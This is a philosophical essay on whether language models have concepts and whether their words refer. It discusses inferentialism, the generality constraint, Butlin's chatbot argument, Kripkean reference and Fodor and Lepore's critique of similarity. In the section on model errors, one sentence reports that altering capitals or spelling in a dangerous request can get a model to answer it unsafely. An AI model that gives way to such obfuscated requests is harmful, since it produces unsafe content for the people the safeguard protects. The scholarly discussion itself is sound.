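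Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, uses this condition against language models. He argues that they conform to regularities in how people use words without following rules, and that even sophisticated behaviour can't by itself give them the standing that understanding requires.

What gives anyone this standing? If a speaker has it just because others hold her to her claims, then people could give it to a language model by treating it the same way, and they already challenge its answers and demand corrections. If that isn't enough, something about the speaker must make the treatment appropriate, and an inferentialist has to describe it without assuming that she already has concepts. In *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, Laurier doubts that Brandom's notion of commitment is normative at all. If he is right, the difference between models and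 people has to lie in what they do.

People and models do differ in how far they can be held to what they say. A person who goes back on her word loses people's trust, and she usually remembers being corrected. A model may correct a mistake for one user and repeat it to the next, because conversations don't normally change its weights. But this results from how companies run their models, and they could run them differently. Two-year-olds are also poor at defending their claims. Adults treat them as answerable for those claims anyway, and this is presumably part of how children learn to answer for what they say.

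### Abilities and free recombination

Hans-Johann Glock and Anthony Kenny hold that to have a concept is to have an ability. For Glock, roughly, a creature has the concept F if it can classify things as F or not F. This takes more than reacting differently to them, because the creature must also be able to misclassify things and correct its mistakes. Kenny's version is stricter and connects concepts more closely with language. He takes from Aristotle a distinction between natural powers, such as the power of dry wood to burn, which it does whenever fire touches it, and rational powers, such as the ability to speak French, which a person can choose not to use. For Kenny, having a concept is mastering a word or other symbol that one can choose whether to use.

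Glock's version makes the second premise of the general argument false. He thinks animals can have simple thoughts, the kind their behaviour can express. If Malcolm's dog gave up on the oak and tried the maple, it would be natural to say it had corrected a mistake. Kenny's version is harder to apply. People can't help understanding a sentence in their own language when they hear it, so using a concept isn't always a matter of choice. Kenny can reply that having a concept only requires being *able* to use it at will. But a language model can sort a list of animals or leave it unsorted, depending on its instructions, and whether this counts as choosing is as unclear as whether the model has concepts.

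Kenny also warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the mistake of taking words for what whole human beings do and applying them to things that aren't enough like human beings, such as brains. The warning is useful in machine learning, where a direction in a network's activations doesn't have the concept DOG any more than a patch of someone's brain does. If anything there has the concept, it is the whole system that answers questions about dogs.

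Gareth Evans proposed a condition that mentions neither persons nor language. According to his generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), someone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for every property G that they have a conception of. So whoever can think that Anne is tall and that Sarah is hungry can think that Anne is hungry. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a hungry number. He thought of thinking about Anne as a single ability, which can be combined with any suitable predicate.

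Being able to recombine representations freely can't be enough for having concepts. A short program can pair every name on one list with every adjective on another, and nobody supposes that it thinks. Free recombination may not be necessary either. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, identifies concepts as the representations people use when they deliberate, and he accepts that these might not be freely recombinable. If they aren't, he says, we would conclude that we had been wrong about what concepts are like, not that people have none. He also thinks there may be no single correct definition of a concept. If a concept is whatever allows general-purpose recombination, then young children, computers and perhaps some animals have concepts. If it must also work with memory, attention and simulation as it does in human thinking, far fewer systems have them.

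### What networks can recombine

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either can't recombine ideas systematically or do so only by imitating a symbolic computer. Researchers now test this with artificial languages, because it's hard to check what was in the ordinary text used to train a large model. They might train a network on sentences where a certain word appears only as the subject, then test it on sentences where that word is the object.

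Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, get nearly all such cases right. But they failed almost completely on new grammatical structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in their training. Researchers later traced some of this failure to quirks in how the tests represented meanings, and the networks did significantly better when those quirks were removed.

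In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, so that it had to work out each language's rules from a few examples. The model then followed new instructions as accurately as people did, and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on trivial variations, and on instructions that required more repetitions than any in its training. The model therefore falls short of Evans's constraint, though people don't recombine perfectly in these experiments either.

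*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes similar abilities in networks with ordinary training. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data, and these new sentences were generally grammatical. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. This kind of failure matters for the generality constraint, because a system that can't reliably keep track of which thing is red and which is blue doesn't have full command of either colour. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever before.

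A network could also get the right answers by relying on memorised patterns rather than recombining anything, so it matters what happens inside it. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner discuss, a transformer learned to read short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which may take its value from a third. Early in training it relied on shortcuts. Later it developed a way of following the chain that worked for any variables and values, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on its activations. Other researchers found that language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a matching "binding" vector to both. If a text says that Anne lives in Paris and Sarah in Rome, Anne and Paris would get one vector, and Sarah and Rome another.

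In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe something closer to a single concept, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It is an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures, and it responds most strongly only when the bridge is present. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and named the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. So the feature affects what the model says, whereas a direction in activation space might only track the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider such features analogous to human concepts. They also stress that models solve problems by parallel mechanisms, which makes the models' understanding radically different from ours.

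The differences also show up in behaviour. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns point to something essential in what we mean by "concept". In 2023, researchers found that models could fail on variants of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Models able to solve advanced mathematical problems have made mistakes of this kind. Griffiths and colleagues note that changing the capitals or spelling in a dangerous request can get a model to answer it unsafely.

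But people make some of the same mistakes. Both people and models are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. A mistake may also have nothing to do with concepts. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so its problem is more like bad eyesight than bad thinking. Similarly, people readily say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody infers that they lack the concept of Moses.

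Particular mistakes also go out of date quickly as models improve. An odd pattern of errors shows that a model works differently from a person, but it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a concept. Burge's patient had the concept ARTHRITIS even though he believed he had arthritis in his thigh. Errors count against a model's having a concept when they show that it can't apply or combine the concept outside familiar wordings. The evidence that models fail in this way is mixed and differs from concept to concept.

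### Where the verdicts differ

| Case | Belief and language | Commitments and reasons | Ability to classify | Free recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Parrot that says "red" | No | No | Not on the strength of the word alone | Not on the strength of the word alone |
| Dog | No | No | Yes for simple concepts (Glock), no if it needs symbols (Kenny) | Unclear |
| Two-year-old | Partly | Partly | Yes | Probably, within limits |
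| Language model | Doubtful without a shared world | Draws the inferences, but its commitments are in dispute | Classifies and corrects itself, but may not choose to | Largely, in what it says |

The thermostat is the only case where every account of concepts gives the same clear answer. The dog's case is strongest if concepts are abilities to classify, and the language model's is strongest if they are elements that can be recombined. The model can easily produce sentences about a hungry Anne or a hungry Sarah, but it has no life in which food matters to it. Food does matter in the dog's life, but nobody knows how freely the dog can combine its thoughts.

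None of these accounts supports the general argument as it stands. Free recombination isn't limited to persons, and neither is the ability to classify, at least on Glock's version. Davidson and Brandom do describe something close to what people mean by a person, but their accounts leave the third premise open. To show that a network isn't a person in this sense, one would have to show that it can't interpret others or answer for its claims. The best case against current models is that they don't yet share enough of a world with us, or keep to their commitments for long enough, but this doesn't show that no network could have a concept.

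### Consciousness, personhood and moral status

If a language model has the concept DOG, it doesn't follow that the model is conscious, because it might classify dogs, draw inferences about them and combine DOG with other concepts without feeling anything. Grzankowski and colleagues think everyday practice gives some reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to models, since these states can be understood in undemanding terms, but they urge much more caution about ascribing conscious experience. Millière and Buckner add that even a limited form of agency wouldn't entail consciousness.

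Consciousness doesn't require concepts either. Brandom calls the difference between the parrot and a real observer of red things the difference between sentience and sapience, so a parrot could see and feel without having any concepts. Davidson, who gave talks called "Why Animals Can't Think", saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts or language than to those with them. If moral status comes from the capacity to suffer, a dog has moral status even if it has no concepts, and a network may lack moral status because it can't suffer, however many concepts it has.

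Being a person also takes more than having a few concepts. On John Locke's classic definition, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself, the same thing at different times. A system could have the concepts DOG and TREE without being able to think of itself in this way.

Some theories do connect having concepts with personhood, moral status or consciousness. On Davidson's theory, nothing has just one concept, and a creature with concepts also has beliefs, desires, intentions and other people to talk to. It would be hard to deny that such a creature was a person, and if having desires is enough for moral status, it would have that too. On Brandom's theory, a concept user is responsible for its claims. Kant bases moral status on rational agency, so a follower of his might think this responsibility is nearly enough for moral status. John Searle held that a state can be about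 something only if it is the sort of state that could be conscious, so on his view something that couldn't be conscious has no concepts. Some particular concepts may also require experience. If Ball and Tye are wrong about Mary, and nobody can have the phenomenal concept of red without having seen red, then a machine with that concept would have had an experience.

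## Whether language models take over human concepts with human words

People get many of their concepts from other people's words. Someone who has only heard of curlews can ask where they live and have false beliefs about them, as Burge's patient had a false belief about arthritis. Language models get their words from the same community of speakers. If learning a word from others can be enough to acquire its concept, a model that has never felt joint pain might have the concept ARTHRITIS too.

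### Butlin's medical chatbot

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin considered a chatbot that a health company might use to advise patients. It receives messages such as "I have a rash", asks questions, and ends by suggesting a diagnosis or calling an ambulance. Only text ever reaches it. Butlin argued that such a system could still have the concepts it needs to understand its patients:

1. To understand a sentence, a machine must share the concepts that its words express.
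2. To have the concept RASH, it must be able to represent rashes, and to combine this representation freely with others.
3. A system can represent rashes only if it has functions that concern them.
4. A medical chatbot can have such functions, and can combine its representations in this way.
5. Its concepts can be about the same things as people's, because language passes on what concepts are about even to those who understand them poorly.
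6. So a medical chatbot can share the concepts it needs.

Butlin thought that having the right concepts is what makes a language meaningful to its user. To understand someone, though, a listener must also work out what they mean on a particular occasion.

The premise about functions comes from a theory of representation that Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed. On this theory, a representation is wrong when it fails to do its job of carrying information. What a system's parts are supposed to record depends on what the whole system is for. The chatbot tends to give better advice when its record of the patient is accurate. So when it records a red patch on the patient's calf, the record is about his calf and not just about the word "calf".

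The chatbot would also have to meet something like the generality constraint. It must be able to record swelling in an ankle or an abdomen, and it would do better if it could suspect shingles before the patient mentioned the disease and choose its questions accordingly.

For the claim that language passes on what concepts are about, Butlin relied on social externalism. Philosophers disagree about how this works, so he took three of their accounts and argued that a chatbot could satisfy each:

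- If deference does the work, the chatbot must be ready to change its usage when people correct it. Suppose it calls a marker-pen stain a tattoo, a user objects, and it stops.
- If shared traditions do, as the Schroeters hold, it must treat its own concept SHINGLES and the word "shingles" as obviously about the same thing.
- On Fodor's and Millikan's accounts, a concept is about what it tracks, and people often track things through what others say. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can rely on a friend who does. A chatbot could track headaches through patients' reports of them.

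This makes the argument fairly robust, since it doesn't depend on any one theory of deference.

The chatbot's ignorance would be unusual, however, because it would have the textbook knowledge that Burge's patient lacked but no sensations, whereas he had felt pain in his joints. Butlin pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and became an author, and to the athlete Zion Clark, who was born without legs and can surely understand a sentence about kicking a penalty. These cases show that no particular sense or limb is necessary, but not that someone could do without all of them, since Keller could touch things and feel pain. Butlin accepted that a chatbot's conceptions might differ from ours more than Keller's did, but he saw no reason to think that different conceptions generally prevent understanding. He thought that even if some concepts require experience, as many philosophers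 say about Mary's concept of red, a chatbot could understand the word "red" with another concept of the same colour.

### Why he denied this of GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to predict the next word of a text. Butlin concluded that it needed to represent only words and their statistics, and that it could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself.

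GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, so one might object that it knew things about the world. Butlin replied that true sentences tend to be common. If GPT-3 could name Richard I as the king before John, it might have represented that John succeeded Richard, or it might have represented that sentences saying so are common. He preferred the second explanation, partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions too.

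People could also use GPT-3 for other purposes, such as answering medical questions. Butlin answered by distinguishing two kinds of function. A thing's proper function guided its makers and so explains its form. Other uses give it only what he called expedient functions, as when somebody props a door open with a dictionary. He held that only proper functions determine what a system represents, because we explain its behaviour by the process that shaped it.

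The denial therefore depends on how OpenAI made GPT-3, and companies now make models differently. After training a model to predict text, they train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Many models also learn from images, and developers reward them for completing tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing programs that pass tests. This further training shapes the model, so any functions the training gives it are proper functions by Butlin's definition. We do not yet know which of these changes give a model functions that concern skin.

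### How training could connect a model to the world

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have any meaning beyond what people read into them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the castaways' messages, and then cuts the cable and answers them itself. They argued that the octopus would not know what "coconut" means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

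In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023, later revised) ask Harnad's question about the vectors in neural networks. They answer that an internal state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. They think models easily meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the training texts were in contact with the world. Most of us likewise know about enriched uranium only through what such people say.

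Functions are harder for language models to acquire. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. Training is also a kind of selection, since it preserves the internal states that help a model score well. If the score depends only on predicting text, those states seem to have functions concerning only text.

Feedback changes what the score depends on. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods, and developers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Training will then preserve internal states that carry information about the world because they carry it, which gives them the function of carrying it. The model may still get things wrong. On this theory, a state is wrong when it fails to perform its function, so only states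 with a function can be wrong.

Real judges have false beliefs, so their feedback might only give a model the function of tracking what judges believe. This is a reasonable worry about particular subjects, but it also applies to schoolchildren. If a teacher rewards answers about volcanoes that match her own beliefs, her pupils still learn about volcanoes and not just about the teacher's opinions.

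Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when models were already impressive without the procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning. Simple animals have internal states that are about things, and a system could produce impressive text without any such states.

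They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations themselves, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Directions in its activations came to encode whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When researchers changed a disc's owner in the activations, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. If they are right, GPT-3 may have represented more than Butlin allowed. But Othello has strict rules and a small board, while ordinary text describes a much messier world.

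Images help less than one might expect. The network CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave it any function beyond matching. A robot body doesn't help either if the model doesn't change in response to what happens to the robot. In the system SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot to carry out, but its weights stayed the same whether the robot succeeded or failed. RT-2's training, by contrast, adjusted the network to choose actions that achieved physical goals.

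Training on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass tests, avoids the problem of mistaken judges. But such training gives a model functions that concern programs, not rashes. By Butlin's standard, a current model can represent rashes if some of its training favoured correct answers about rashes, as training for factual accuracy on medical questions would. His reason for denying concepts to GPT-3 therefore doesn't apply to most current chatbots, although it may still apply for subjects on which nobody has trained them to be accurate.

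This theory has a strange consequence for a network whose randomly set weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. The network would give the same answers as the trained model, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would not represent anything, because nothing selected them. If so, examining a network's activations alone could not show what those activations represent.

### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

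Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that language models, like people, can refer to things. The argument uses the example of someone who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but she can now ask who he is and whether he is still alive, and her questions will be about him.

He starts from Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the man while knowing almost nothing about him. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

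This seems to exclude models if they have no intentions, and Koch assumes for the sake of argument that they have none. He replies that people mostly use names automatically. Once someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference unless she decides to use it differently. She needs an intention only when she first learns the name, to ensure that she will go on using it as others do. Koch thinks a model's design ensures this instead, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts. On his view, the names in a model's output therefore refer to whatever they refer to in those texts.

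The argument also covers words for kinds. Kripke thought people could introduce "gold" by pointing to samples and applying the word to everything of the same kind, and that later speakers inherit the word as they inherit names. Koch extends this to social kinds such as money. He claims only that the words refer, not that the model refers to anything by using them.

That restriction matters because reference isn't enough for meaning something. If I read aloud a Hungarian sentence about Budapest without knowing any Hungarian, the name refers to Budapest, but I haven't told anyone anything about the city. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and says its scope would be limited even if it worked. He thinks it is enough that models perform what J. L. Austin called phatic acts, which means producing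 words of a language in its grammar. On his view, words of any kind carry their usual meaning when used this way. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the Kripkean approach against this alternative. Both views concern the meaning of the words, so neither shows that the model means anything by them.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that the names refer but denies that models are links in Kripke's chains. According to the paper, training uses what people wrote only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. Some of the paper's evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence. The comparison with counting isn't quite fair either. Counting doesn't teach anyone to use "and", but training leaves a model using "Feynman" much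 as informed people do, and it does so because they used the name that way. The remaining disagreement is about whether a link in the chain must treat earlier uses *as* uses of a name.

The paper's alternative is that a model's words refer because of what its designers intended. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and a bank's computer sends an offer to "Samuel". The name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has him in mind. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature because its makers designed it to. The designers of ChatGPT meant it to give true and relevant answers, and on this view its answers have truth values because the designers succeeded. This would justify treating the answers as true or false, but it makes their reference derivative, like that of the thermostat's display, which is about the temperature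 even though nobody thinks the thermostat has the concept TEMPERATURE.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that even the words in a model's output have meaning:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
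3. So their outputs have no meaning.

Hattangadi and Schoubye begin with an ambiguous word. Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she meant seems to settle what "bat" meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and that something about the speaker must determine which one she is using. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car.

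They require only that a speaker like Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that the animal concept leads her to say "bat", even if she never thinks about linguistic conventions. They argue that models don't meet even this requirement. Software first cuts the text into chunks based on how often they occur, not what they mean, and gives each chunk a number. The chunk "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The model then learns only which chunks tend to follow which.

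However, "bat" has the same vector in every sentence only when it enters the network. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, training encourages models to produce vectors that depend on context, so in later layers "bat" can have one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. If one of these vectors stands for the animal and leads the model to produce "bat", it seems to do what Sita's concept does. Hattangadi and Schoubye could answer that the vector stands only for patterns in text. But then ambiguity would no longer support their case, and they would need to argue that training can't give the vector a function concerning animals.

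Externalists reply to the first premise by arguing that a speaker can defer to the community without any particular intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words models take in have a history of use, so they aren't mere shapes, and that this history is enough for "Peano" to refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that externalism allows a speaker to be ignorant of what fixes a word's reference, but doesn't make intentions unnecessary. Kripke himself required an intention to defer. Even if a model had a general intention to speak as the community does, that intention wouldn't settle whether "bat" meant the animal or the equipment.

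They allow one exception. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which sort of bat it was, the original speaker's intention settles what she reported. Language models aren't always in Sita's position, because they usually compose new sentences, and there is often no original speaker whose intention could settle the matter. Koch's appeal to design explains how a model could keep to earlier usage without intending to, but it doesn't explain which of two established uses a word has on a given occasion. To explain that, he would need something like the context-dependent states.

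Hattangadi and Schoubye also reject a comparison between models and photocopiers, which produce meaningful pages without intending anything, because a copier preserves an author's words and a model doesn't. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that a model's outputs are sensitive only to statistics that go along with being understandable to people, not to whether people can understand them. An externalist can accept that the two models would be identical and still hold that their words differ in meaning, as with the two physically identical patients in Burge's thought experiment.

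On their view, a model's text seems meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with a sentence that an ant had accidentally traced in the sand. The pretence is useful, since someone who asks which mammals can fly will learn something by taking "bat" in the answer to mean the animal. But if a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to say that its sentence is false, and on this view only the reader's interpretation can be false.

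### Democracy, love and "here"

The example about Bologna comes from Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models*. They want to be able to call such sentences false. They allow that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument may work for names like "Peano", but they object to extending it to words in general. Chains of use for "Peano" lead back to a man, but they say that chains for "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" would lead back to concepts in people's minds, which organise what people know, feel and do. Words like "here" and "us" raise a different problem, since they depend on the speaker's location or intentions, and it is unclear where a model is.

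They also have deeper doubts because they are internalists, who think that meaning depends on what is in a speaker's mind. Following Peter Strawson, they say that people, not words, refer to things. In their view, people communicate because their individual languages overlap enough, not because they share words tied to things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same example to support the opposite conclusion. They think people acquire the idea of democracy through social learning, not direct contact with an object, and that a model can join this chain of learning in the same way. They seem right about how people learn the word. But if the chain leads back to a way of organising knowledge and action, using the word in the usual contexts may not be enough for a model to take over the concept. The model would also need to organise its own information in a similar way.

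### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed in 2022 that a concept's content lies largely in this organisation, meaning its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice, prime numbers or quarks directly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that, on this conceptual-role view, text is a good source for the relations that give such words their meaning. On this view, a model could have content without meeting Butlin's condition about functions, provided its internal states were related in the right ways. There is some evidence of such structure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found representations of space and time in Llama 2. But it says it is unclear whether the theory fits models, because the way they process text doesn't resemble the reasoning that conceptual-role theorists describe.

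The view works best for logical words. Arguably, meaning *and* by "and" is just being ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic circuit can have the same structure. An AND-gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but 1 and 0 may stand for high and low voltage rather than truth and falsity. The pattern amounts to the concept AND only if its inputs can be true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more willing to accept this account of "and", but they doubt that relations among representations can explain how other words are about things in the world.

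*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related objection that models learn patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world itself. It calls the patterns that models learn shadows of meaningful use. Yet most people also know about quarks only from reading. The objection is stronger for words like "rash", which people also connect with what they see and feel.

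Putnam's beliefs about elms and beeches were nearly the same, yet his words for them referred to different trees, so relations among concepts don't fully determine reference. A conceptual-role theorist can accept this and say that chains of use determine what a word refers to, while relations determine the rest of the concept. But if *every* relation matters, as holists think, no model has exactly the same concept as any person.

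### What each argument would establish

If Koch's argument succeeds, many words in a model's output have the same reference as when people use them. Under the Fregean constraint, sharing a reference isn't enough for sharing a concept. Sainsbury and Tye's originalism comes closest to making it enough, but it also requires later users to intend to use the concept as others do. The appeal to designers' intentions would also establish only reference. Green's argument would show that a model's words have their full ordinary meaning, but not that the model has concepts of its own.

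The theory of functions would show that some of a model's internal states are about things in the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say this doesn't amount to understanding. Butlin adds the ability to combine these states and their connection with public words. He also argues that a chatbot's concepts would present things as ours do, because people who share a word normally take it at face value without having to interpret it. Only his argument would therefore establish sameness of concept in the full sense. But it concerns the concepts chatbots could have, and applying it to a particular model requires evidence about that model's training and abilities.

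Conceptual-role accounts would show that a model's concepts are structured like ours, though on most versions of these accounts that makes them similar to ours rather than the same. If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, the words in a model's output don't refer to anything, and a reader who learns from them is relying on a useful pretence. None of the arguments in favour of models would establish that they fully understand, because that also requires working out what a particular speaker means on a particular occasion.

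## Similarity in place of sameness

On conceptual-role accounts, a language model would have concepts similar to ours, but not the same. Some philosophers think people's concepts are also only similar to each other's, and that this is not a problem. On their view, Anne and Sarah need only similar concepts of dogs to talk about dogs, and sameness is a limiting case that may never occur.

Replacing sameness with similarity appeals most to holists, who have to say that the astronomer and a colleague have different concepts of Venus if they disagree about Neptune. But one disagreement among thousands of shared beliefs would leave their concepts nearly alike, and that may be enough for conversation. Duhau Girola relied on this point when she gave up the publicity requirement.

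Jerry Fodor thought that similarity between concepts couldn't replace sameness, and he argued against the idea with the philosopher Ernie Lepore. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) complain that people who appeal to similarity seldom say how they would use a notion of similarity if they had one. Their main target is the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had proposed a way to measure it.

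### Churchland's map

Churchland's theory, which he called state-space semantics, holds that concepts are important points, regions or paths in a space of neural activity (*Neurosemantics*, Churchland 2007). Machine-learning researchers use the same kind of space, with one axis for each neuron or artificial unit. Fodor, by contrast, took concepts to be wordlike symbols.

One of his examples was a face-recognition network that the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell helped to develop. According to *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023), the network's training set contained 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 of scenes without a face. After training, faces fell in one region of the network's space and other scenes in another. The region for faces had a male part and a female part, and each person had a smaller region inside one of these. The average of the points in a region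 is its prototype, and a point midway between the male and female prototypes corresponds to a face whose sex is hard to tell. On this view, a concept is a region around a prototype, and two concepts are more similar the closer their regions are.

In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Churchland's former student Matthew Brown argues that the theory also fits language models. A network trained on human writing should form a map of its patterns, and so indirectly of the world that people write about. Brown adds that such knowledge is second-hand and comes through a medium that Churchland often criticised. Critics say that models can't reason because reasoning proceeds in sentences and follows rules of logic, but if Churchland was right, people don't basically reason that way either.

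### Four jobs for a theory of meaning

Fodor and Lepore list four things people have wanted from a theory of meaning and argue that similarity probably can't provide any of them.

The first is truth conditions. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead, and a theory gets this result by assigning the property of being dead to the words "is dead". A theory based on similarity would presumably assign a range of properties similar to being dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is fairly similar to being dead, so the sentence could come out true while Nixon was still alive. Calling the sentence only *roughly* true in that case doesn't help, because dogs resemble cats and nobody would call "dogs are cats" roughly true.

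In composition, the meanings of words determine the meanings of longer expressions. "Brown" makes the same contribution to "brown dog" as to "brown cat", so someone who knows the words can understand both phrases. Any part of a word's meaning is also part of the meaning of every sentence that contains the word. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity doesn't carry over in this way. "Cat" resembles "leopard" in meaning because both words name felines, so it resembles part of the sentence "the leopard is on the mat". "Leopard" resembles "explosion" because both words name dangerous things, so part of that sentence resembles part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage". But nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar in meaning to "cat". The example uses two different kinds of similarity, and a defender of similarity could insist on a single fixed measure. Even then, small differences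 between words could add up over a long sentence.

Translation looks more promising because translations can be better or worse, and a translation of a translation may differ greatly from the original. But a language has infinitely many sentences, so a theory of translation must consist of a dictionary and rules for combining its entries. If the dictionary matches words that are only similar in meaning, the rules must preserve that similarity in every sentence they produce, which raises the problem of composition again.

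The last task is to explain what people do. If someone wants something and believes that only a certain action will get it, then, other things being equal, they try to perform that action. This explanation works only if what they want is the same as what they believe the action will get them. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as much like diamonds as they can, but someone who wants diamonds may not want imitations. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a tiger in it may look very like one without, and that telling such situations apart is a large part of what minds are for. It makes no sense to ask in what respect two things are identical, but merely similar things are always similar in some respect, and which one it is can matter a great deal.

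Much of this does not apply to a more careful version of the proposal, in which only comparisons *between* thinkers are a matter of degree. Anne's concept of being dead could apply to exactly the dead and combine with her other concepts without loss. Her wish for a diamond and her belief about what the jeweller sells would involve the same concept because both are hers. Fodor and Lepore themselves say they know of nobody who wants to replace sameness of reference with similarity of reference.

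However, this version still needs sameness of reference between people, because without it they couldn't contradict each other. Lalumera called this combination of one referent and similar content the weaker sense of sharing a concept. It suits most defenders of similarity better than it suits Churchland, who denied that reference has the central role tradition gives it. Fodor and Lepore expected him to answer that he was giving up the old aims of semantics along with the old theory. They objected that this would mean accepting new aims that nobody had stated.

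### The problem of shared dimensions

Their other objection is that Churchland had no measure of similarity between different people's concepts. Suppose a face's position depends on three axes, one of which is nose width. If we replace nose width with the owner's weight, closeness in the space will no longer predict which faces look alike. Distances are informative only if we know what the axes stand for, and comparing positions in Anne's space with positions in Sarah's seems to require that their axes stand for the same properties. But then we need to know when two axes have the same meaning, which is the question similarity was supposed to let us avoid.

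Fodor made the same point without any geometry in his 1998 book, in a passage quoted in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002). Suppose that two people have similar concepts of George Washington because they share many beliefs about him. Either their beliefs are literally the same, and the theory relies on sameness after all, or their beliefs are only similar, and the theory explains similarity by similarity.

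People's axes presumably differ. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara that mine lacks. Nothing in Churchland's theory, as Fodor and Lepore understood it, determines how similar this makes our concepts of Nebraska. Even people with the same axes may weight them differently. One person may think being well read is important for philosophers but not for engineers, and another may think the reverse.

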